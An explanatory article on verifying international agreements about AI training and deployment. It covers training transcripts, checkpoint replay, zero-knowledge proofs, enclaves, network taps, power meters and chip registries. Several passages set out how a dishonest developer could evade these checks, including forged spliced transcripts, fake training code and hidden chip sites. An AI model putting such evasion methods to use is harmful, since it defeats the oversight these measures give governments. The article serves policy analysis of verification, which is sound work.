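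The scheme assumes that tampering leaves visible damage. Some later attacks on enclaves weaken this assumption because they use a device between the processor and its memory, which an attacker could remove before an inspection. The chips' software also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the developer lets inspectors monitor.

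### Replaying parts of a training run

A toy model multiplies its input by a single weight, w, which is currently 2. For the input 3, the model gives 6, but the correct answer is 9. The squared error is (9 − 3w)², and its slope at w = 2 is −18, so a larger weight would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.01, one training step changes the weight to 2 + 0.01 · 18 = 2.18.

In Shavit's scheme, the developer keeps a transcript of the training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at regular intervals. Checkers pick random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, rerun the steps between them, and see whether they get the same weights, allowing for small differences due to rounding. They check only a sample because rerunning everything would take as much compute as the original training.

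This requires computers that both sides trust. Shavit calls them a trusted cluster and would cut them off from all outside networks. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later, the developer loads the transcript itself into the cluster, which checks it against the hashes and runs the tests.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, explains how two hostile states could share such a cluster. The verifying state supplies and guards the computers. The inspected state controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. If each test outputs only a pass or fail, it reveals at most one bit of information, like the verdict of a cryptographic box.

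The verifying state may want to use the same type of chip as the developer, but that chip could contain a hidden backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the developer's code to run on other hardware as a cross-check. The verifying state could also imitate the chip in software, but an expert they interviewed estimated this would run around 10,000 times slower.

A dishonest developer might also forge the transcript. It could join parts of two different runs, so that only the step where they meet is false. If a run has 100,000 steps and the checkers replay 1,000, they have a 1% chance of replaying the false one. Running a test that needs little compute on every checkpoint, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights, would be more likely to find it. The developer could also write "training" code that simply copies in weights it has computed beforehand.

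Baker and colleagues collect several defences. The checkers can require random starting weights and a random data order, and they can test whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training examples, as a genuine one should. Requiring a random order does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes. All these tests are rules of thumb, and Shavit leaves designing a provably secure method to future work. The checkers have an advantage because the developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests they will run.

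### Proof of training

The two states would not need a shared facility if they used zero-knowledge proofs of training like ZkAudit's, because the developer could make the proofs in its own data centre. In the toy example, a proof of inference covers only 2 · 3 = 6. A proof of training also covers the error, the slope of −18 and the new weight of 2.18, and links that weight to the next step.

Proving training takes more computation than proving inference. A training step uses about three times as many operations per token, and calculating the gradients adds nonlinear functions that need their own lookups. Training also changes the weights at every step, so it can't reuse one commitment to them as inference does. Proving only a random sample of steps is not enough, because the developer could swap in a different model during a step it doesn't have to prove.

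Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights, about three times as many as ZkAudit's largest model has. Proving each training step, on a batch of 16 images, took about 15 minutes.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for proving fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, rather than training from scratch. It works on models with up to 13 billion weights. It uses a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA might train two tables of 4,096 by 8, which together hold only 0.4% as many numbers. The proof covers the computation through the whole model, the slopes and the updates. It could help enforce a rule about changes to an approved model, but it does not show how the original weights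 were produced.

Shavit rejected cryptographic proofs in 2023 because they could not handle the largest training runs, and they still cannot. Even if a proof of training had FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, proving the trillion-weight run in Shavit's example would take 100,000 H100s nearly three years.

### What the main proposals rely on

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) name Shavit's scheme as the main inspiration for much of their work. They describe two designs for checking what a data centre computes. In the first, enclaves on the AI chips produce signed commitments to the code, weights and data they use. In the second, special network devices produce commitments to all the traffic. In both designs, the inspected state later reveals the committed data inside a neutral data centre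 that the parties have built and secured together. Programs there test whether the computation followed the rules.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could ideally detect violations on its own. The technical layers use security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure physical effects such as power use. The other layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

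| Technique | Shavit | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Minor role | Protects data on the way to the neutral data centre | Can prevent network taps from reading traffic |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Too costly for large training runs | Not part of either design | Not one of the six layers |
| Enclaves or similar chip features | Record snapshots of the weights | Basis of the first design | One layer, with serious doubts about security |
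| Trusted recomputation | Replays parts of training | Tests the revealed data in both designs | Replays parts of training and inference |

*The role of each technique in the three proposals.*

Harack and colleagues suggest using both of their designs at once, so that a state would have to defeat two independent systems to cheat. But Baker and colleagues point out that enclaves encrypt the data that chips exchange, so a network tap reveals little unless the inspected state shares the keys.

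The devices could be used for spying or sabotage. Both reports recommend simple designs that the two states examine or build together. This is easier for network devices and sensors because they can be made with older manufacturing methods. It is much harder for a leading AI chip, because checking the whole structure of a finished chip requires taking it apart layer by layer, which destroys it.

### One approved model in a declared data centre

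Suppose two states agree that a declared data centre with 10,000 H100s may serve only one approved model. They could combine the tools as follows:

1. They test the model in the shared facility and record a commitment to its weights.
2. Inspectors count the chips, check the wiring, and install network taps and power meters.
3. The data centre answers its users. The taps hash the traffic into and out of the servers, and the operator stores the questions and replies.
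4. Each day, the inspectors pick 500 replies at random. The operator sends the stored data for these to the shared facility, which checks them against the hashes, reruns the approved model and reports only pass or fail.
5. The inspectors compare the amount of declared work with the amount that the chips could have done.

If another model wrote 1% of the replies, the 500 reruns would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one of those replies. Baker and colleagues think exact reruns are feasible if the operator uses whole-number arithmetic and records details such as the random seeds. They estimate that storing the data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of producing the replies.

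The operator could replace the reruns with zero-knowledge proofs. At FlashProve's overhead, proving 500 replies takes as much computation as producing 36,000, which a data centre of this size could easily spare. The proofs would also have to hide the users' questions.

Neither reruns nor proofs show that the chips did nothing else, so the fifth step is the hardest. Baker and colleagues give a formula:

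chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose the approved model uses 100 billion weights per token, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, and the operator declares 1.2 trillion tokens a day. The declared work is then about 2.4 × 10²³ operations a day. An H100 can perform up to about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 40% utilisation, meaning the program achieves 40% of the chip's peak speed, the declared work accounts for about 167,000 of the day's 240,000 chip-hours.

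The other 73,000 chip-hours equal the full-time use of about 3,000 chips. In a year, at the same utilisation, these chips could perform more than 100 times as many operations as GPT-3's training took. But all 10,000 chips may instead have served the approved model at 28% utilisation. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the program and the hardware. A power meter can show whether chips were idle, but the chips would be busy in both cases. More detailed measurements might distinguish the two, because different programs draw power in different patterns, though a dishonest operator might learn to imitate the expected pattern.

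| Tool | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | That the weights have not changed since the test | Whether anyone is using them |
| Proof of inference | That the approved model gives this reply | What else the chips computed |
| Proof of training | That these weights came from this data and method | Whether the developer trained other models |
| Enclave | That a chip ran the approved code and weights | Whether its owner has broken the hardware |
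| Network tap | Which data entered and left the servers | Work inside a server, and the content of encrypted traffic |
| Replay in a shared facility | That sampled work matches the declaration | Rare false steps and clever forgeries |
| Power meter | Roughly how busy the chips were | What they computed |
| Chip registry and inspections | Where the registered chips are | Chips that never entered the registry |
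| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Signs of any kind of violation | Violations by a small, loyal group |

*What each tool could establish if it works as intended.*

### Chips that nobody declares

A state could follow every rule in its declared data centres and still train a forbidden model in a secret one. No cryptographic method can show that another computer does not exist, so the verifying state has to account for the chips.

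Shavit proposes a directory of chip owners that starts at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their production. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and record each change of owner. Each chip's unique mark could be as simple as a patch of glitter glued to it, which inspectors photograph and later check against the photo.

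Losing track of even a small share of chips could matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If 0.1% of 4 million H100s went missing, the 4,000 chips would be almost enough for the year-long training run in Shavit's example. They would draw about 3 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is less than many ordinary factories use. Power-grid monitoring or satellite images could help find a huge data centre, but probably not one this small, especially if its owner put it underground or split it among several sites. Chips sold before the registry began are another gap.

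The two reports disagree about how small a site inspectors need to watch. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to thousands of chips working for several months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models efficiently across many distant sites, so they would extend the checks to small data centres.

Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working without regular permission. Hidden chips would soon become useless, but whoever gave the permission could switch off another country's AI by withholding it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve, or letting the inspected state issue its own permissions while the verifying state watches.

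People may notice violations that monitoring devices miss, and many people can be involved in developing a large model. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper names 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in private, so that a whistleblower's meeting would not stand out. This would work less well against a small, carefully chosen team, and developers will need fewer people as AI takes over more of their work. A government may also learn of a secret site through spying but keep quiet to protect its source.

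### How soon the tools could be ready

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that rules about data-centre computation could not be verified with the tools then in place, but could be after five years of serious effort. They thought network devices and sensors might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new chip features would take several years. They expected only limited verification of detailed rules about AI-enabled weapons, even after five years. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack still argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

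Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the devices. They expect that states could get around both the chip features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. Tapping every link between AI chips would mean redesigning some of the fastest hardware in a data centre. Taps between servers are easier to build, but they miss the traffic inside each server, and recording 100 gigabytes a second between servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with much less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

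According to one assessment, most of the technical problems in verifying an agreement were receiving little or no research in early 2025. It counts $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices. If the security features in existing chips prove too weak, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.
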